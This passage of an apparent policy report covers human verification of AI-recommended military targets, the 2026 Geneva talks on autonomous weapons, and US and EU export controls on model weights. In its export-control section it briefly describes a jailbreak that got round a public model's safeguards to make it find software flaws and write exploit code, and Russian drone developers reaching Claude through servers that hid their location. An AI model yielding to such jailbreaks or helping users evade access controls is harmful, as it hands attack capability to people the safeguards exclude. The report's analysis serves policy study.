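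The law requires what is "feasible", which most states take to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. An officer may have two minutes or less to check a launcher that is about to fire, but can leave a barracks that has stood for 20 years until tomorrow. So the officer should divide the list. If 30 targets are urgent or simple, checking them at two minutes each takes an hour. The remaining 140 minutes allow ten minutes each for 14 more, and the other 56 have to wait. An army is not obliged to strike everything on a list. A commander who insists on all 100 by noon without a military reason makes verification impossible and shares responsibility for the result.

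At Minab this approach would probably have worked. A recent satellite image showed walls, separate entrances and a playground, and the school had its own website. An officer with ten minutes and a reason to doubt the database could have found at least one of these, and a computer could have found them too. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want an automatic check against public services such as Google Maps to flag anomalies for a person to review. That would be a good use for a general-purpose model, because an error in the check would waste an analyst's time, while an error in a recommendation can kill people.

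### Nobody has to write it down

No published rule clearly requires the officer to record any of this. The Protocol's article on precautions does not mention records. States must investigate suspected war crimes, and written records make that much easier, but the duty to investigate does not specify what an officer must write when approving a target. The Pentagon's new software instruction may require a record of the model's version, but not of the officer's reasons.

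The Senate committee's defence bill would require records of the data and logic behind target selection. The requirement applies to autonomous weapons, and the officer's approval keeps the system out of that category, so the bill would cover candidate 37 only if read broadly. Senator Gillibrand's bill does cover software that recommends targets, but it doesn't require a log of each decision.

Armed forces may well keep target files under classified procedures, but Central Command's answer about al-Rawi suggests that those files do not reliably show whether software proposed the target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology behind the choice of target. The agency Whitworth led does put a standard notice on intelligence products that AI has generated. A useful record would also include the model's version, the instruction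 it received, the sources it cited, the officer's independent source and the time of approval. Software could save nearly all of this automatically, so the usual objection that paperwork slows operations is weak here.

### Whether targeting law is enough

Many specialists share Rosen's complaint that neither law nor policy has dealt with such systems. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* urges regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons, which have received most of the attention, including at the Geneva treaty talks. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) explains that leaving the final decision to a person does not fully solve the problem, because the software has already shaped what a commander can foresee, compare and justify. In the example, the officer never sees the buildings the model left out, and sees the others in the order the model ranked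 them.

The example supports much of this. No rule sets a minimum time for reviewing each target or a maximum error rate for the list, and no outside official has to examine the model before the officer relies on it. An update from the supplier could change the ranking overnight, and the officer might never learn of it.

But it is harder to show that the gap is specific to general-purpose models. Lavender, which used older software, raised the same problem. The decisive fault at Minab was a stale database entry that any analyst could have copied by hand, and a new legal category for AI recommendations would not have covered it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI amplifies existing failures and builds them into the institution. General-purpose models add to the problem mainly by taking over work that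 used to make people think, such as writing out the reasons for a strike.

Those who think targeting law is enough, because it applies whatever the technology, can add that it clearly instructs the officer to approve only targets someone has verified, and that it gives the commander a clear instruction too. Crootof holds a version of this view, blaming the Pentagon's process rather than the technology. She notes that the department adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, hired about 166 people to carry it out, and eliminated those posts under Hegseth. The plan also had a military purpose, because each strike on a misidentified target wastes a weapon. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan.

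Her account also contains the best argument against relying on existing law alone. An honest mistake is generally not a war crime, and neither American nor international law gives the victims of an accident a right to compensation. The duty binds the officer, but if the officer approves candidate 37 in good faith and it turns out to be a school, probably nobody will face a penalty. Al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence and, according to his brother, no money.

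The duty of precaution already fits the officer's decision to approve a target well, so the law does not need a new category for it. The law does need procedures for checking compliance: a record of each approval, a second source for each target, and measured error rates for each version of the model. A defence ministry could adopt all of these by internal order, and they would apply equally to Lavender, Claude and a paper list.

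Congress may soon get some evidence of how the human check worked at Minab. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months. In October the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way, so the House bill's 30-day period would not have started.

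## The Geneva talks on a treaty for autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting an instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. The working definition they will start from does not mention AI, but it covers a weapon containing a frontier model quite well. The draft covers the model's supplier and updates much less well.

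### Protocols and consensus

The CCW itself contains only general rules, and its 128 parties add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each state chooses which protocols to accept but must accept at least two. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

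The parties have sometimes reached consensus in good time, as in 1995, when they banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had made them standard equipment. That protocol defines the banned weapon by what its designers meant it to do. A ban defined this way would be easy to evade with a general-purpose model, because the developer did not design the model for any one job.

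According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. The group is made up of government delegations, and any party can attend. In 2023 the parties told it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegations could work on the contents while still disagreeing about whether they wanted a treaty.

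Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, based the talks on a single draft that he kept revising. He told delegates at a preparatory meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal meetings on it over three years, according to a transcript on the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* page. (The UN produces these transcripts by speech recognition and does not treat them as official records.) Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* describes insistence on holding one of the wider convention's meetings informally, and treats this as part of a general decline in multilateral diplomacy.

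### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in a session that began on Friday 4 September and ran past midnight. Paragraph 25 defines these systems as at least one weapon and a set of technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. The international lawyer Aurel Sari quotes the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) and calls it a mixed success.

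Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record that he understood the paragraph to apply based on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose, according to a UN transcript. The group had considered but not adopted definitions based on purpose or primary function. He also explained that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it decides which objects belong, the weapon is still autonomous. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction.

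ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the prohibitions in the July draft. The most important forbids using an autonomous weapon when its user cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as humanitarian law requires. The adopted report still restricts weapons that cannot comply with that law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In September Switzerland described the structure as "two-tier", with clear prohibitions on some systems and regulation of the others.

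The report requires human judgement and control over the permitted weapons and specifies how people are to exercise them. One measure appears to concern changes to a mission, because Türkiye put on record that it does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised. Türkiye also insisted that human control does not mean constant direct control in every phase. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to decide what form it takes. The report therefore affirms human control but does not settle whether a commander who sets the area and duration of an attack before launch has exercised enough of it. The Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves the same question to the reviewing officials.

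Other elements deal with legal reviews, measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, and responsibility and accountability. The group dropped several provisions on the way to consensus:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Link between weapon and software | Components had to be "functionally integrated" | Components need only be "operating together" |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Required in how the weapon works | All four references removed |
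| Design and development | Mentioned alongside use | References removed |
| Applicable law | All international law | International humanitarian law |
| Ethics | Mentioned | Reference removed |
| Targets | At one stage, only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | No such limit |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and some other states for weakening provisions that had wide support. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". In den Bosch removed one paragraph, which Austria said dealt with manufacturing among other matters, and left it for possible future negotiations. He explained, in a session recorded on the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) page, that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" risked watering down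 existing duties.

The ICRC accepted the July draft as a basis for negotiation but asked the group to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It also asked the group to restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, because these are far less likely to be civilian by the time the weapon strikes. A bus that carried troops in the morning, for example, may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The group adopted neither proposal.

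### Whether the elements reach a frontier model

The Army drone that hunts air-defence launchers with a small general-purpose model on board fits paragraph 25. The airframe, warhead and model operate together, and nobody intervenes between launch and explosion. The operator has typed in a category of target, so the exception for a specific group does not apply. The attack can kill because launchers have crews. The drone fits even though the developer trained the model mainly to write code and answer questions. A test based on the model's purpose would have let a ministry argue that a general-purpose model was not part of an autonomous weapon because it was not built for one.

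The definition also addresses a model that runs at a headquarters, picks a truck as a target from sensor data and sends a drone to hit it without human approval. Under the Pentagon's directive, officials could argue that the model is not part of the weapon. The phrase "operating together" in the Geneva definition makes that argument much harder to make. Sari points out that in a network, one node may find a target, another confirm it and a third strike it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. In den Bosch told delegations the new phrase means the same as "functionally integrated". Sari doubts this, because the older phrase suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work.

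Sari worries that the looser phrase, combined with the word "capable", covers too much. Read literally, it could include equipment that merely might contribute to an autonomous attack, and a state might then have to give that equipment a weapons review. A general-purpose model would be an extreme case, because a copy of Claude on a classified network could help write a budget and then, with one new connection, supply coordinates to a drone. A sensible reading would cover the model only in the configuration linked to the weapon, which is also how a lawyer would have to review it.

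A decision-support system, which recommends targets to an officer, falls outside the definition in ordinary use because the officer's approval is a human intervention. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, drew the same conclusion about an earlier draft. But the adopted wording depends on what a system can do. If an administrator can switch off the approval step, the system can attack without approval, and on a literal reading it is already an autonomous weapon. Few delegations can have intended that, and it is hard to believe that the United States would have joined a consensus that put much of its own targeting software into the category. The next round of drafters will still have to say how easy it must be to remove a human check before a system counts as autonomous.

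The elements barely apply to suppliers. A model in a developer's data centre is not combined with any weapon, so it falls outside paragraph 25, and the elements no longer refer to design and development. Türkiye stated that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Armenia wanted a provision on transfers of military technology with autonomous functions, but the September draft did not include one. An army could therefore fully comply with the elements even if its supplier told it nothing about a new version of a model. Any duty to give notice would have to come from a contract or from national law, such as the reporting rules in Senator Gillibrand's bill.

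An agent that attacks computer networks would probably be outside the definition too, because the CCW deals with conventional weapons and the definition requires at least one weapon in the combination. A model that disabled a hospital's power supply could kill people and still not meet the definition.

Updates are the hardest case. The launcher-hunting drone still meets the definition after a model update, since it can still select and engage targets. If the adopted report keeps the prohibition on unpredictable effects in its July form, the prohibition applies to each use of the weapon, not just its first approval. A commander who launches the drone the day after an untested update can no longer be confident of what it will attack, so the launch may be unlawful even if the previous day's launch was not. This is an advantage over the directive, under which the service that wants the update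 effectively decides whether it is substantial.

But the rule gives the commander very little help in applying it. The July draft required the weapon's functions to be adequately predictable and reliable, and to be tested in realistic and varied conditions. These were the terms that mattered most for frontier models, and a ministry could have used them to decide what to measure after each update. According to In den Bosch, the text now replaces them with a requirement that people can understand how the weapon may be used and what effects to expect. A ministry could claim to meet that with a short briefing for operators.

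### The Review Conference

The elements have no legal force of their own. The group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference endorse them and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue. The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and it failed, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Khaama Press. Governments instead gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the experts are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according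 to an explainer by the Turkish broadcaster Anews.

The mandate goes somewhat further than the last one. Since 2023 the group had been able to formulate only "elements", and now it has to produce an instrument. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding text was "still open". She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. Procedural disputes had meanwhile kept the conference from its usual review of how states carry out the convention and its existing protocols.

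The mandate's wording favours the sceptics in one respect. An instrument on the "application and implementation" of existing humanitarian law can explain what that law already requires, but the sceptics can now argue that the new prohibitions campaigners want, such as a ban on weapons that target people, are outside the group's task.

### Who wants what

The United States reportedly opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, but it joined a consensus that leaves a binding protocol possible. Russia says it sees no convincing case for new limits and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. It calls the CCW the best forum and any other forum counterproductive. China has asked for a mandate that everyone can accept, reached by consensus.

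Britain welcomed the September report and wanted a follow-up that could win broad support inside the CCW. At the preparatory meeting it neither demanded a treaty nor ruled one out. France said in September that the text "is not a treaty" but had enough in it for consensus. France and Germany have promoted the two-tier approach for years. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the conference committee responsible for autonomous weapons, called the report a solid foundation for future work. Austria said that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing.

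The ICRC said after the conference that states had missed an opportunity. It still wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Before the conference, it joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The coalition also complained that governments had shut observers out of many of the discussions.

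Support for negotiation has grown quickly by the standards of these talks. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Halfway through the conference the figure had reached 98, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These tallies come from groups that campaign for a treaty or support the campaign, but they are consistent with Reuters' figure of around 100.

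Votes at the UN General Assembly in New York are less encouraging for the campaigners. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to adopt a resolution calling for negotiations. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to The New Arab's *Guterres urges legally binding restrictions on 'killer robots' and autonomous weapons*. Earlier resolutions got 164 votes in 2023, 166 in December 2024 and 156 in November 2025, according to the news site AlgeriaTech. Support has stayed at about the same level, though the 2026 text asked for more than the early ones. The opposition has become more important because the United States has joined it since December 2024, when only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no.

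Governments have also made voluntary promises. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It covers military AI generally and deals with updates more directly than the Geneva elements do, asking states to check that systems that keep changing have not lost their critical safety features. A series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague the same month. About 60 countries, including the United States, backed a "blueprint for action" at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. None of these texts has an enforcement mechanism.

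### Delay, existing law and consensus

If the experts keep to their schedule, they will recommend a legal form 15 years after the parties first took up the subject. Brazil's ambassador, Federico Meyer, complained after the conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. He is right about the timing. All the frontier models that the Pentagon has bought appeared after the talks began, and several more generations will appear before the new mandate ends.

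However, the pacing problem does not explain the delay very well. If the technology had advanced too fast for the diplomats, their definition should be obsolete, but it covers a language model on a drone without naming one. In den Bosch said that he wanted a definition able to "withstand the test of time", and the group has probably achieved this by not listing technologies. The delegations could not agree on whether to be legally bound, which has been in dispute since long before language models were good enough to put in a weapon.

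Collingridge's dilemma fits better. In 2013 few armed forces had much to lose from a ban. By 2026 the Pentagon was requesting tens of billions of dollars for its autonomous warfare group, and a treaty would restrict programmes that already have budgets, suppliers and commanders. The American move to the opposing side in New York is consistent with this, though a change of president explains it at least as well.

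Russia's view that existing law is enough has some support in the elements. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that every "must" in the text reflects an existing duty and applies only to states that already have that duty. The ICRC asked for extra rules partly so that the text would not merely restate humanitarian law. If the critics and the sceptics agree that most of the text is a restatement, making it binding as it stands would change less than either side suggests.

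The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye belong to the CCW but not to the First Additional Protocol, so the treaty duty to review new weapons does not bind them. A binding protocol with a review clause would extend that duty to any of them that joined. Existing law also does not specify when a ministry must repeat its tests, which is the practical question that comes up every few months with frontier models.

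The consensus rule usually gets the blame for the lack of progress, and the campaigners' case against it is strong. Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. A proposal failed in Geneva despite the support of around 100 of the countries there. Russia, which helped to block it, also objects to any other forum. The General Assembly decides by vote, so the majority could start negotiations in New York without Russian or American consent. The treaties that ban anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) are precedents, since both came from states that had given up on the CCW.

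Those treaties also show the drawback of negotiating without consensus. The United States, Russia and China never joined either of them, and five European states near Russia have recently left the mine ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States would not directly bind the armed force that has bought the most from frontier developers. The benefit of consensus is that the United States and Russia have agreed, if only as a working text, to a definition that covers networked software and general-purpose models.

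A majority treaty could still affect frontier models through their buyers. Suppose Belgium joined one that prohibited weapons with unpredictable effects, then considered buying an American drone that runs a language model. Belgium would need test results for the version it was buying and for each later version. The treaty would not require the supplier to provide them, but the supplier would lose the sale if it refused. The effect would depend on enough customers asking for the same results.

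The experts can improve the text before then without settling whether it will be binding. The most useful change for general-purpose models would be to restore the requirements of predictability and reliability, and to require states to repeat their tests whenever new software could alter what a weapon selects. Such a rule would apply equally to image classifiers and frontier models, so delegations could keep their neutral definition. The states that had predictability and reliability removed from the text in September would be the hardest to persuade.

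## Export controls on model weights and model access

The text that governments adopted in Geneva has no rule on transfers, so whether a frontier model may go to a foreign army depends on national export law. All four developers that won Pentagon contracts in 2025 are American, and American export rules currently have no entry for model weights. The one rule with such an entry dates from January 2025. The government never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed it on 19 November 2026. In June, however, the Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models for 18 days with a private letter to the company.

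### Two American systems

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for dual-use items under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau gives each sensitive item a classification number, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on that number, the destination, the recipient and the use. Exporters can send unlisted items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries or blacklisted recipients, or for certain forbidden uses.

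The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control exports of the defence articles on the US Munitions List. These rules are much stricter, and an exporter generally needs approval for every destination, including allies.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Depends on the list entry. Giving source code to a foreigner inside the US counts as an export, but giving object code (the form a computer runs) does not | Software directly related to a defence article counts as technical data, in either form |
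| Know-how | "Technology": information needed to develop, produce or use an item | "Technical data": information needed to design, build, operate, repair or modify a defence article |
| Help to foreigners | Mostly free, but Americans may not support certain military-intelligence and weapons-of-mass-destruction work | Helping a foreigner design, modify or use a defence article is a "defence service" and needs approval |
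| Published material | Outside the rules, with exceptions for some encryption software and files for making guns | Outside the rules once in the public domain, but the State Department has maintained that releasing technical data first requires its approval |

An export can happen without anything crossing a border. If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, US law treats this as an export to China, called a "deemed export". SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, teaches its members that a phone call, a factory tour or access to a computer can count as an export.

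Model weights fit awkwardly into these categories. They resemble object code, because a computer runs them and nobody can read them, and a foreign employee in America may receive object code without a licence. But the 2025 rule classed weights as technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. On that view, if the bureau listed a laboratory's weights, the laboratory would need a licence to share them with many of its foreign researchers.

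Both systems also exempt some software developed for general use rather than for a particular product. The drafters probably had ordinary components in mind, but the exemption also describes frontier models well.

### The rule that listed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created entry 4E091, which controlled the weights of what the bureau called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The entry covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It excluded open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

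A companion provision extended the control to some weights that foreign companies produced abroad with American technology. If a customer trained a model on computers rented from a cloud company and might send it abroad, the cloud company was supposed to ask about this and apply for a licence if necessary, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

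Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Nvidia had opposed the rule, and the administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". The bureau promised a replacement.

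The formal repeal took another 18 months. The Harvard Law Review wrote in June 2026 that the administration had rescinded the rule in 2025, when it had only announced that it would. Entry 4E091 stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the November rule removed it and the provision on foreign-made weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The November rule regulates rented computing power, mainly to stop Chinese companies from training models on American chips in other countries' data centres. It adds no new control on weights. A licence is now needed to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second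 multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second at 16-bit precision, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The rule calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" throughout because a presidential order requires it. The bureau's announcement describes the text as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this description as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule.

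### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 from anywhere in the world. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

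Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that made Fable find software flaws and write code to demonstrate them. The government feared the jailbreak would give anyone Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

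The letter is the first American control on the use of a frontier model, and its legal basis is weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds: a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied the regulation to every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

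Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a model as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the bureau advised that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Fable's users never received its weights. Harvard Law Review draws a comparison with object code, which is not a deemed export when given to a foreigner in America, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

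The government's best answer is distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's replies to a huge number of questions. This transfers some of the original's ability, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do it. But the risk of distillation justifies limiting bulk questioning by people who might be building a model, not cutting off Legion LegalTech, a customer that has employees in Canada and sued on 23 June. Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could call its models published software. That argument is weaker because the public could use the models but not obtain them.

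On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, but he gave no criteria. The withdrawal probably left the court little to decide in Legion's case, so the theory that access is an export remains largely untested.

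Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether other models, including open ones, had the same abilities (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that export controls imposed by letter do not need the review by other departments that licences get, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

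The episode does not fit well with the claim that law moves too slowly. An official restricted a frontier model within days of its release and changed his mind in less than three weeks, far faster than Congress or the Geneva talks could have acted. But other developers cannot learn from the letter what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

### One model, four transfers

Suppose an American company has trained a closed, general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and the model writes good code.

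When a French defence company uses a US model over the internet, no entry on the export control list applies and, on the Bureau of Industry and Security's traditional view, nothing has been exported, so the company needs no licence. Other rules restrict some customers, however. Treasury sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud services, and the export regulations forbid Americans to knowingly support military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia and a few other countries. That ban covers services, so it applies to a chatbot subscription whether or not a reply counts as an export. But it covers only knowing support, and the Russian drone developers who used Claude had rented servers that hid their location.

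Where the developer runs the model also matters now. Holland & Knight explains that the November rule can cover a foreign data centre whose customer is "providing SI models to" a Chinese company. If the developer served many Chinese users from a data centre in Malaysia, it might use enough chips to trigger the licence requirement, and a rule about hardware would then limit access to a model. The rule would not cover the same service from a data centre in Virginia.

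Next, the developer installs a copy on a British classified network. This is plainly an export, because the file leaves the country. Under entry 4E091, it would have needed a licence or one of the bureau's exceptions for lower-risk destinations. Now that the entry is gone, an ordinary commercial version is an unlisted item and can go to Britain freely. American rules still apply after export, so the British could not lawfully pass it on to an embargoed country. They could keep using the copy even if Washington later cut off online access.

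If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to obtain and redistribute, the weights are outside the EAR, and publishing them normally requires no permission. Even the Diffusion Rule would have allowed this. A Chinese army laboratory could download the model the same day, and American export law would no longer apply to that copy.

The US government could, however, write a rule that controls dangerous model weights even after they are published, as it has for some gun files. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas group, Defense Distributed, to take down its files for a 3D-printed pistol. The Commerce Department later took over regulating most gun exports and kept a control on files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, even if someone has posted them online. Developers would argue that a similar rule for weights restricted free speech.

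Finally, a weapons manufacturer trains the model further on classified images so that an attack drone can use it to identify air-defence launchers. The drone is on the Munitions List, and the new weights count as technical data because they are software directly related to it. Exporting them almost anywhere requires State Department approval, though since 2024 an exemption has covered approved companies and agencies in Britain and Australia. The original model is still treated as general-purpose.

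This boundary works well when someone changes the weights, but less well when the manufacturer leaves them unchanged and only adds a written description of a launcher, as the Army might do with the drone in the earlier example. The controlled part is then the description and the software connecting the model to the drone. A foreign army could replace both within weeks, or download a published model and do all the work itself.

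Under ITAR, Americans need a licence to help a foreign military with a defence article, even if the help relies entirely on public information. If Polish officers adapt a published model for a drone, American law is not involved, but an American who flies to Warsaw to help them needs the State Department's permission. The most effective control at this stage is therefore the one on assistance from Americans. Frontier developers that place their engineers with military customers, as OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows, would have to take it seriously if they offered the same service abroad.

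### Cyber tools

Export law's category for hacking software dates from December 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control tools connected with "intrusion software". They defined this as software made to evade a computer's defences and then extract data, alter it or run outside instructions.

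The control covers products specially designed or modified to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software, but not the intrusion software itself. The drafters mainly had commercial spyware in mind.

Mythos very probably falls outside the control on intrusion software, even though it can generate such software, because its developers trained it for general use and did not specially design it to write exploits. The general-purpose exemption supports that conclusion. The case would be different if a developer trained the same model further for offensive hacking, because that would modify it for the controlled purpose. A version with its safeguards removed falls between these two cases. Removing a refusal arguably adds nothing to the model's design, but that refusal may have been all that prevented the user from obtaining a working attack.

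A model's outputs are easier to classify than the model itself. If a user in Jakarta asks how to build a program that evades a company's security software, and the model explains it in usable detail, that explanation may be controlled technology. Harvard Law Review reports that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested individual outputs might be controlled in this way. His theory is strongest for cyber tools, because the control list has an entry that the output could match. Lutnick's letter named two models without using this theory or identifying any controlled item that they would help someone develop.

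Controlling outputs would also be hard to administer. A developer would have to classify millions of replies. The rules exempt technology that people exchange to disclose or fix vulnerabilities, but the same paragraph can help a defender patch a system and an attacker break into it. An American licence exception also allows many cyber exports to friendly countries, unless the exporter knows that the user intends an unauthorised attack. Filters inside the model can make some of these distinctions while the model is in use, which a licensing officer cannot do.

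The history of the 2013 control shows the risks of adding frontier models to the list. In 2015 the American government published a draft rule to implement the control, and security researchers protested that it would stop them from reporting flaws across borders. The United States went back to Wassenaar, won exemptions in 2017 and put its rule into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the agreement. The delay improved the rule, since the first version would have hurt the people who repair software.

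### Wassenaar and the European Union

The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe, but not China. Its control lists take legal effect only when members put them into national law. Members change the lists by consensus, so Russia can block a new entry, as it can block agreement in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. The arrangement also does not control software or technology in the public domain, so controlling published weights would require changing that basic rule as well as adding a new entry.

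The United States no longer waits for international consensus before imposing export controls. SEMI describes Wassenaar as the baseline for American chip controls until 2022, when Washington began issuing its own. The Diffusion Rule took the same approach to model weights, which had no Wassenaar entry. Acting alone is faster, but foreign competitors can still sell what American companies cannot.

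The European Union's dual-use regulation, in force since 2021, applies directly in all member states. Its main list follows Wassenaar and the other international regimes, so it includes the intrusion software controls. Military goods come under separate national lists, so the launcher-hunting model would need a national arms licence, while the base model would be covered by the dual-use regulation, if at all.

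The EU text is broader than the American one in two ways. First, it defines export to include "making available" software or technology electronically to people outside the Union. But a French developer whose model answers questions from customers abroad does not obviously make its software available, because the customers never receive it. Second, it lets authorities require a licence for unlisted items in some cases, such as items for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or cyber-surveillance tools that may be used for internal repression. A general-purpose model that a foreign police force wanted for monitoring dissidents might qualify if officials classed it as a cyber-surveillance tool. However, most frontier models are not designed for surveillance, so they would be hard to fit within that definition.

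EU countries can adopt national controls too, and in 2025 the European Commission added items, including quantum technology, that had been blocked in the Wassenaar Arrangement. So Europe could list model weights without Russia's consent. It has had less reason to do so, because the leading closed models are mostly American.

### Whether weights are worth controlling

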